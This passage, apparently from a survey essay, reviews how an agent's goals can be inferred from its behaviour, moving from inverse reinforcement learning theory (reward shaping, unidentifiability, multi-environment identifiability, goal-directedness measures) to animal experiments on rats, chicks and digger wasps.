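| Entrance to first junction | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| First to second junction | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| Waiting at second junction | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −2 |
| Second junction to door | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

The robot still goes through the door, even though the rewards in the last column seem to favour the second junction and penalise the door. Waiting forever would give it −2 per step, or −20 in total after discounting, while leaving gives −10. Every plan from the second junction is worth exactly 20 less than before, so the order of the plans stays the same. This holds in general because the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no later choice can affect it.

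According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, these additions and a change of scale are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further knowledge of the environment. If the observer knows the environment, other changes may preserve them too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set for a given task.

It is debatable whether shaping changes the goal at all. If two reward functions recommend the same actions in every environment, an observer who only wants to predict the robot can use either. The difference matters when someone puts the inferred reward into another machine. A machine that used the last column with a discount rate of 0.5 would lose only 4 in total by waiting at the junction for ever, so it would stay there rather than lose 10 by going through the door. With the original reward, it would leave at once.

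### Goals and the way an agent pursues them

So far we have assumed that the robot is good at getting what it wants, but people often aren't. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

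With no limits on the planner, any reward function fits any policy, since the planner could be one that produces this policy whatever the reward. The natural reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and find that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation that fits. For the woman walking home, they are:

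- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these walks regardless.
- At each corner she wants to do exactly what she does there, and she never looks beyond her next action.
- At each corner she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does there, and she always picks the action she wants least.

Any explanation that fits must generate her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program, so it is nearly as short as any explanation that fits can be. This result holds in any programming language that can express those extra lines briefly. It can fail in others, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0.

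Another rival explanation reverses both halves of the correct one. Where p picks the actions that best serve a given reward, −p picks the actions that serve it worst, and −p is given the reward −R instead of R. The two reversals cancel, so this explanation produces the same policy and is only two minus signs longer than the correct one. Under this explanation, the woman wants to be anywhere but home and always picks the actions that serve that goal worst.

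In practice, this reversed explanation seems more troubling than the other three. "She wants nothing" has to include a program for her whole policy, and the shortest such program may well contain a map and a search for the way home, even though none of that is labelled a goal. "She wants to do what she does" gives no prediction for a street where nobody has watched her. The reversed explanation predicts every detour in every city exactly as well as the correct explanation does, so watching her in more places can't rule it out. Someone who only wants to know where she will go next can ignore the difference, but a robot that accepted the reversed explanation and tried to help her would lead her away from home.

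Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

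"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour can't supply these. People often agree about what someone else was trying to do, so presumably they share such assumptions. Some psychologists model these judgements as planning in reverse, working back from actions to goals.

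The result applies to an observer who has only the agent's complete policy. It doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent, such as a stored representation of home. But finding such a representation would not be enough to identify the agent's goal, since the observer would still have to determine whether the agent uses it to approach home or to avoid home.

### Blocking the corridor

If we again assume that the robot is reasonably good at getting what it wants, changing the corridor can help us tell some of its possible goals apart. For example, one test could put a barrier across the right turn at the second junction. A separate test could remove the barrier and add an exit straight ahead at the first junction.

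| Possible goal | Barrier at the second junction | New exit at the first junction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | Takes the long passage | Turns right as before |
| Keep turning right | Steers into the barrier again and again | Turns right as before |
| Get out of the corridor | Takes the long passage | Leaves by the new exit |
| Nothing | Could do anything | Could do anything |

The goals "reach the door" and "keep turning right" fitted the original behaviour equally well, but they predict different actions once the barrier is in place. A robot rewarded for steering right will press against the barrier, as James's iron filings pressed against the card. If the robot takes the long passage instead, we can reject "keep turning right" as its goal. We still need the new exit to tell whether it wants to reach this particular door or just wants to leave. An agent's switch to a new method supports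 one goal over another only if the two goals predicted different actions.

### Identifying a reward from several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's rewards by repeatedly changing its environment. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one, and the agent passes through y when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls shows that y does have a reward. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives some idea of how much more it values x.

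Two reward functions count as the same here if they differ only in units or by a constant, because measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars, or adding a dollar in every state, doesn't change which behaviour is best for the agent. An experimenter with unlimited control over what each action does can then find the reward function in two stages.

First, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. Then the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying in a middling state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the middling state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment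 halves the range of possible values for all the states at once, so it takes about seven experiments to find each value to within 0.01. For 100 states, the whole procedure needs about 21 experiments.

Richens and colleagues recover an agent's world model by offering it bets on outcomes whose value the observer knows, then inferring the probabilities. Amin and Singh do the reverse, using bets with known probabilities to infer the values. Neither method works when both the probabilities and the values are unknown.

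Real experimenters can't make a mouse jump between opposite corners of a maze, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. On a 10 × 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. They report that choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was effective.

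Experiments can never rule out a constant reward, because an agent that wants nothing could behave in any way. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent always chooses a best action, and that its reward depends only on the state and is the same in every maze.

An agent that sometimes chooses worse actions can reveal more about its goals than one that always chooses the best, provided its choices follow a regular pattern. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that try every action occasionally but favour the better ones, with a known degree of randomness. If such an agent turns right 80 per cent of the time, the observer learns that right is better than left and by how much. Behaviour in a single environment still does not determine the rewards. With four states and three actions, there are 12 rewards to find, but the action probabilities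 supply only eight independent numbers, leaving one unknown for each state.

An agent chooses each action both for its immediate reward and for what it expects later. A man who takes a dull job may like the work or may expect a promotion. It would help to watch someone with the same tastes who cares less about the future, or to watch the same man in a firm that never promotes anyone. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both cases.

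Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different" for an observer to recover the reward. The observer records what each action does in both environments in one table of numbers and calculates its rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If there are n states, the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

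They also found a common case in which no number of environments or agents is enough. Suppose the state includes something whose changes depend only on its own past, such as the weather. The woman may love rain or hate it, but nothing she does affects whether it rains, so her walks can't show which. Her feelings about rain don't matter for predicting her walks, but they would matter if she could move to a drier city. More generally, Rolland and colleagues prove that observing agents in two environments can sometimes be enough to find the best policy in a third, even when the reward remains uncertain.

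| Work | How the agent chooses | What the reward depends on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Always a best action | State | Units, a constant, and whether the agent wants anything |
| Cao and colleagues | Better actions more often, with known randomness | State and action | A constant, if the environments differ enough |
| Rolland and colleagues | As in Cao and colleagues | State and action | As in Cao and colleagues, plus the value of anything that changes independently |

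The assumption about what the reward depends on matters because shaping attaches rewards to *transitions*, such as moving from the second junction to the door. If an agent's reward can depend on transitions and its discount rate stays fixed, shaping leaves its behaviour unchanged in every environment, so no set of mazes could detect it. All three papers also assume a known planner, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop. An observer who changes the environment can learn a great deal about an agent's goals, but only after assuming how the agent pursues them.

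### Agents that would have acted differently

An observer may also want to know whether a system has a goal at all. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

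Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side the remaining 25 per cent. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese in 70 per cent of trials. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the change, should start choosing left, because that now usually takes it to the right. A mouse that simply goes right will keep choosing right and get the cheese in only 30 per cent of trials.

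This is a stricter test than the barrier test. The robot in the corridor could pass the barrier test without changing its policy if it had a fixed rule to turn left when the right turn is blocked. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rule itself would change. Their algorithm uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Richens and Everitt's proof, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), uses similar policy changes to recover the agent's causal model.

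A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed. This fits the definition of a goal used here, which allows whatever shaped the agent to do the selecting. A network that reads about a change and then acts accordingly is harder to classify, since its choices adapt while its stored program stays the same.

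The criterion also depends on the agent knowing that its environment has changed. If the mouse keeps going right after the ice changes, it may have no interest in cheese, or it may not have noticed the change.

### Predicting a known goal in a new situation

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses a medical example to show that knowing an agent's goal doesn't make it predictable either. An AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of each treatment on the patients it has met. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, also matters. The problem is to predict which treatment the system will prefer when it treats patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

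There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The first answer in each pair in the table shows whether the patient does well under treatment 0, and the second shows whether the patient does well under treatment 1. The system might have either of two models of the disease, A or B.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug (both models) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
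|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share doing well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, and a system with either one would choose treatment 1. With the drug, a system with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 80 per cent to 20, while a system with model B prefers treatment 0, by 80 per cent to 40. The earlier data cannot show which model a system has.

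Bellot and colleagues define the system's *preference gap* as the difference between the two expected results under its own model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the gap is 0.6 under model A and −0.4 under model B. Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 works only for type 4, so together they contribute 0.2 to the gap. Nobody has seen the other three types at level 1. They would add 0.6 to the gap if they all did well only under treatment 1, and subtract 0.6 if they all did well only under treatment 0, so the gap can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

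Behaviour has narrowed the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1, but it hasn't ruled out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that, when the system has no other information about a patient, an observer can rule out one treatment if and only if another would do better even on the most unfavourable assumptions about everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients were already at level 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 20. Even if treatment 0 worked for all ten unfamiliar patients, it would work for only 30 of the 100, while treatment 1 would work for at least 80. The observer could then be sure that the system won't choose treatment 0.

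The theorem therefore allows a firm prediction when the new situation is mostly familiar to the system. Watching a grounded system in several environments further narrows the range of possible decisions. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they cannot rule out any decision, whatever behaviour they have seen.

Uncertainty about the system's goal widens the range again. The system may have learned to pursue its own measure of health, which matches the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the doctors' measure is good. In this case, the limits given by Bellot and colleagues put the gap between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range returns to −1 to 1.

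A similar result holds for whether a system regards its own decisions as fair. On one definition, a decision about a patient is fair if the system believes that the outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the system believing this, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system intends to be unfair. The observer also cannot conclude that the system is close to being fair.

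Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a causal model, or at least acts as if it does, and that it chooses the best action according to that model. Even with these generous assumptions, the medical example remains undecided.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Since behaviour rarely determines a single goal, one can ask instead how well a proposed goal explains it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure based on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. They compare two predictions of the agent's actions. One assumes that it acts at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. The score is

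the highest average, over levels of competence, of log(probability of the action if the agent pursues U) − log(probability of the action by chance)

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome that it can't affect.

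A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They mention that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. That would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming that an agent that reliably avoids cheese doesn't want it. The reversed explanation of a cheese-loving mouse would still fit.

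When the observer doesn't know the goal, the method tries many utility functions and uses the highest score. In a simulation on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by increasing the number of goal squares from one to four. The score for the true goal fell because more policies would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a goal that rewarded only those squares better than it fitted its actual goal.

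The measure also can't distinguish some means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the final one. For example, if the robot can get to the street only through the door, it scores at least as high for reaching the door as for reaching the street, even when its goal is to reach the street.

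The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for wanting to perform its own actions, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. If the observer leaves out the outcome the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective, and they find further conceptual and technical problems in the definition. They don't think looking inside the system avoids the difficulty, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a goal there.

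Finally, the score applies only to the conditions under which the observer watched the agent. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish a true goal from one that only happens to fit familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

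## Animals whose usual method is blocked or reversed

Psychologists were altering mazes to find out what rats had learned long before anyone tried to calculate an agent's rewards from its behaviour. John Watson held that a rat in a familiar maze performs a chain of movements, each triggered by the feel of the one before. If so, a rat that has to move in a different way should lose its place. Macfarlane, a psychologist at Tolman's university in California, published a test of this in 1930. Some rats learned to swim through a maze and then had to wade through it on a submerged floor, while others learned in the opposite order. Both groups still made mostly correct turns after the change.

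Swimming and wading feel different, so the result counts against Watson's chain. It is weaker evidence for a map, because the corners were in the same places and a rat that had learned "left at the first corner, right at the second" could follow that rule whether it swam or waded. The rats had learned something more abstract than a series of muscle contractions, but the experiment doesn't show how much more abstract.

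### Learning a maze without food

In the same year, Tolman and his colleague Honzik reported an experiment that changed the goal instead of the method. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. Tolman called this *latent learning*, learning that doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

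This resembles the walker's first trip from work to a pharmacy. The rats had explored the maze while it contained no food, so they had no chance to store a routine for getting food, but they might have stored one for getting out. The experimenters lifted every rat from the maze when it reached the end, which may have been enough reward to teach it the turns, and the unfed rats' errors fell a little over the days. If so, the food only gave the rats a better reason to use what they had already practised. The sudden improvement is hard to explain if each reward strengthens the right turns only slightly, but it doesn't show whether the rats had learned the maze's layout or a list of turns.

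### Places and turns

Tolman's laboratory next built a maze that could distinguish learning to go to a place from learning to make a turn. It was shaped like a plus sign, with two opposite arms for starting and two for food. In the *place* task, the rat started sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south, and the food was always in the same arm, such as the west. In the *response* task, the starts varied in the same way, but the food moved too, so that the rat could always reach it by turning right. Rats learned the place task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for a place is a simpler and more primitive tendency than turning right.

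Other laboratories got the opposite result. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes an experiment by Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan. They trained rats to run from one starting arm to one food arm, so a rat could find the food equally well by learning the place or the turn. The surroundings were uniform except for a reflective disc ten inches across. When the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that the disc was a poor test of place learning, because a rat that followed it might have learned only to run towards a disc. Later experimenters put many objects around the maze, left them in place, and started the rat from the opposite arm. From there, the rat has to make the opposite turn to reach the old food arm.

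The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in a 1957 review of the dispute that rats use whatever relevant cues they have and are not by nature learners of either sort. Later work supports this. Plentiful landmarks favour place learning, and bare surroundings favour turning. Adding landmarks slows rats down on the response task, presumably because they keep going back to where they last found food. Gaps of 30 seconds between runs help rats learn places, while gaps of 15 to 30 minutes help them learn turns. Stress, such as the smell of a predator, pushes rats towards turning.

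Practice also affects which method rats use. After a little training in a maze with plenty of landmarks, most rats go to the place, and after a lot of training most make the turn. This order doesn't always hold in water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform. Some experimenters have found no early preference in these mazes, and others have found that rats rely on the turn first and the place later. Goodman suggests that the stress of swimming may explain part of this difference.

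Tolman had already suggested an explanation in his 1948 paper on *cognitive maps*, his name for an animal's stored knowledge of the layout of its surroundings. A broad map lets an animal work out a route from a new starting point, but a narrow "strip-map" covers only one path. He listed too much repetition of the original path among the causes of narrow maps, along with brain damage, too few landmarks and overly strong motivation or frustration. If he was right, a rat that has switched to turning has a narrower map than before. Alternatively, the rat may still have the broad map but have stopped using it.

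### Recovering the place

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They trained rats to go from the same starting box to the same food arm, four times a day. They tested each rat once from the opposite box on day 8 and again on day 16, after a total of 14 days of training. Three minutes before each test, they injected the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus with either salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that briefly blocks activity in the surrounding tissue.

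| Injection | Test on day 8 | Test on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the food's place | Made the usual turn |
| Anaesthetic in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the usual turn |
| Anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's place | Went to the food's place |

The rats given salt water show the ordinary shift from place to turn. Without a working hippocampus on day 8, rats could not use the place and had not yet formed a strong habit of turning, so they chose either arm. By day 16 the habit had formed, and their choices no longer depended on the hippocampus. The most important result, in the last row, is that fully trained rats went to the place when the caudate nucleus was silenced. Packard and McGaugh concluded that the representation of the place had remained intact. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes this representation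 as having been "un-masked".

A detour does not show whether the animal had a map, searched for a way round or fell back on a spare routine. In the plus maze on day 16, there was no obstacle to get around. The behaviour of the rats given salt water suggested that they knew only a turn. The anaesthetic could not have taught the other rats where the food was, so they must have kept that knowledge through the days when the turn would normally have controlled their behaviour. This is direct evidence that the model stayed fixed while the behaviour changed, which was only an assumption for the walk home.

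The evidence has limits. Each rat had only one test on day 16, so nobody saw the same rat make its usual turn and then go to the place under the anaesthetic. We infer from the rats given salt water that the rats given the anaesthetic would otherwise have made their usual turn. All the rats had also been tested once from the opposite box on day 8, so that start was unusual for them but not new. "Representation of the place" may also be too strong a description, because a rat could reach the place by heading for a familiar window, without knowing how the window, the arms and the door are arranged.

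Packard later injected glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, shortly after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus were already making the turn on day 8. So the two kinds of learning seem to develop side by side, and strengthening one early can determine which controls the rat's behaviour. Other experimenters have found that silencing the hippocampus sometimes speeds up learning of the response task, as if the two were competing.

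A habit can likewise persist without showing in behaviour. In experiments that Goodman reviews, researchers used light to switch off the infralimbic region, a small part of the frontal cortex, in rats that had learned a habitual turn in a T-shaped maze. The rats lost the habit and then formed a new one. When the researchers switched the region off again, the new turn disappeared and the old one came back. So the persistence of a state doesn't show that it is a model. Packard and McGaugh's result favours something like a model because their rats also had to turn the opposite way to reach the food's place, which a stored turn could not have produced.

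### Shortcuts and recordings from the brain

An animal with a broad map should be able to take a shortcut it has never travelled. Goodman counts such shortcuts among the evidence from Tolman's laboratory that rats make inferences about a maze, but shortcuts are not secure evidence that rats have maps. In the best-known experiment, from 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. Tolman's group then blocked the route and opened a fan of new paths, and about a third of the rats chose one that led close to where the food had been. But a lamp had stood near the food throughout, so the rats could have been heading for the light. In a related test by Grieves and Dudchenko in 2013, rats failed to take a new shortcut, though they could take one they had travelled before.

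Recordings from the hippocampus give better support. In the early 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells there, now called *place cells*, that fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2013 Pfeiffer and Foster recorded many of them at once while rats looked for food in an open arena. Before a rat set off for a remembered location, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, in the same order as if the rat were running there. This happened even when the combination of start and destination was new to the rat. In a study published in 2022, Widloski and Foster moved barriers around such an arena. The sequences then followed paths around the barriers in their new positions, although most of the cells still fired in the same places as before.

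This closely resembles the walker's evening on Mill Street, when a barrier changed the route but left most of the map as it was. A recording shows that information is present, but not that the animal uses it. The same limit applies to a probe that reads a map from a language model's activity. Silencing the hippocampus affects what rats do, but it disables everything else the region does along with the map.

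Some non-mammals, including sharks, goldfish and turtles, can also solve the place task. Damage to the part of their brains that biologists think corresponds to the hippocampus impairs their performance on this task but not on the response task.

### When the food loses its value

A rat may know where food is and go there for some reason other than getting the food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, experimental psychologists at Cambridge, introduced a test for this in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free, whatever they did. The experimenters then paired one of the two foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and afterwards let them press the lever again without giving them any food. Rats pressed less if the illness had been paired with the food from the lever than if it had been paired with the free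 food.

Withholding the food during the test is essential. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat could gradually learn to stop pressing because each press now had an unpleasant result. To stop pressing when no pellets come, it has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that presses only because the lever triggers the action can't do that. The test is called *outcome devaluation*. In a further experiment, Adams found that rats which had earned 100 pellets passed the test, but rats which had earned 500 kept pressing after the food was spoiled.

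Goodman reports that in mazes, place learners generally change their behaviour when the food is devalued and response learners generally don't, which fits the usual description of turning as a habit. In one experiment, mice trained until they relied on the turn kept seeking the food after it had been paired with illness, as expected of a habit. But when they started from the opposite arm, they relied on the turn less than before. The same animal may therefore look less habitual when it doesn't start from its usual place.

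Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these results into a definition in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). An action is goal-directed, they proposed, only if it meets two criteria:

- **The belief criterion.** The animal acts because it has learned that the action brings about the outcome. If the food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, it should press less, and if pressing starts to prevent the food, it should stop.
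- **The desire criterion.** The animal acts because it currently wants the outcome. If the food loses its value, it should press less.

The belief criterion requires an internal model of what the action does, and the desire criterion requires a goal, so an animal can meet one without the other. Succeeding by a new method isn't enough to show that it meets either. Macfarlane's rats changed from swimming to wading, but the food at the end was as valuable to them as before, and the same turns still led to it.

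Adams's result suggested that long practice would turn people's goal-directed actions into habits too, and a small experiment published in 2009 seemed to confirm it. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments and reported in 2018 that all five had failed. People who had practised for longer were just as ready to stop working for an outcome that had lost its value as those who had practised less. This may not mean that human actions stay goal-directed however much people practise them, because a few days in a laboratory may be too little practice, and people who have just been told that an outcome is worthless will probably be paying attention.

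In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues revealed habits in people by giving them little time to think. Participants practised pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then learned new keys for some of the symbols. With enough time they pressed the new keys, but when they had to respond within a fraction of a second they often pressed the old ones. Slower, more deliberate control had been hiding the habit, whereas in Packard and McGaugh's rats a habit had hidden what they had learned about the food's location.

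### Chicks in the looking-glass

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether very young chicks could reverse an action when its effects were reversed. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. A tracking mechanism moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other half, it moved half as far.

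Suppose the cup starts at a distance d and the chick walks a distance x towards it. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap becomes

d + 2x − x = d + x

so every step towards the food makes the gap bigger. The chick can reach the cup only by walking a distance d the other way. If the cup moves half as far, the gap becomes d − x/2, and the chick will catch it by walking 2d. Hershberger also varied what moved. For some chicks only the cup did, while for others the walls and landmarks moved along with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time.

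| What moved | Success when the cup moved twice as far | Success when the cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

On the last day, Hershberger turned the mechanism off and gave the chicks ten more trials. All four groups succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time, so the chicks that had spent ten days chasing the food away were neither too weak to reach it nor uninterested in it.

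The chicks for which only the cup moved improved at first but then got worse. Glittering tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and these chicks learned to walk to the tape, stop, turn and eat. Then they began to turn too early. Once a chick was facing the cup, it ran at it, and the cup moved away. Some ended up treating the cup like prey, pecking casually at the wall before turning suddenly to lunge.

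Hershberger proposes that a chick chooses what to approach, and a feedback loop then automatically controls its legs to make that thing loom larger. The mechanism that moved the cup turned the loop's corrections into errors. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater fails for the same reason. Chicks in the easier condition had to walk twice as far as usual to reach the food and did so easily, but a loop that keeps a chick walking until the cup is close would produce the same behaviour without any model of how the cup moves. Some of the flexibility that impresses observers may require only this kind of loop.

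Heyes and Dickinson used these chicks as an example of behaviour that looks goal-directed but fails the belief criterion. If the chicks had walked towards the cup because they believed this would get them to the food, 100 trials should have changed that belief. This seems right about the chicks in this alley, but it is harder to say what follows for older animals. The chicks were four days old when training began and had hardly walked before. People steering a boat with a tiller for the first time often push it the wrong way, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know where they wanted to go. However, they usually learn quickly, whereas most of the chicks never learned.

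Chick No. 3, in the group for which everything moved, nearly solved the problem, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, apparently looking at the wall above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it stopped too soon and looked at the cup, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. Hershberger compares it to a typist at a falsely lettered keyboard, who does well until he looks down. The chick had found a way to avoid the faulty loop without changing it.

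An observer who saw the chicks only in the reversed alley might infer that they wanted the cup to be far away, since their actions reliably produced that result. The trials with the mechanism turned off make that interpretation very hard to maintain. This inference relies on changing the environment and on assuming that a chick that walks to food and eats it wanted the food.

### The digger wasp

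A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* is philosophers' favourite example of an animal that can't change its method. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Supposedly, she will repeat this for ever. Dennett used the story for some 30 years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is mechanical.

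Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that it had never been quite true. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket 40 times and that she had never varied her behaviour. A few lines later he described another colony of the same species, in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Wasps in a third place repeated themselves as the first had, and Fabre treated the second colony as an exception. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, and Hofstadter took it from a nearly identical passage in a later Wooldridge book. Wooldridge had probably found it in a popular work on biology, but he left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph of that work, that did change its behaviour.

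The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested that wasp on three days. On the first day, she went back in alone four times and pulled her grasshopper straight in the fifth time. On the second, she took it straight in after they had moved it four times, and on the third, she went in alone seven times before taking it straight in. Later studies found between three and about twenty repetitions. In the most careful of them, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to 15 different positions around the entrance. Twelve wasps went back into the nest alone every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

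Even the repetition may be more sensible than it looks. Some wasps enter the burrow head first and turn round inside, so the "inspection" puts them in position to pull in the prey. If they skipped it, they would have to learn to turn somewhere else. Brockmann thought going back in was a reasonable response to prey that can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. A parasite may also have entered the nest in the meantime. If "start again whenever the prey has moved" works well in the situations wasps normally meet, then repeating the routine 15 times shows that a wasp has a fixed rule for this step, but it shows little about the rest of her behaviour.

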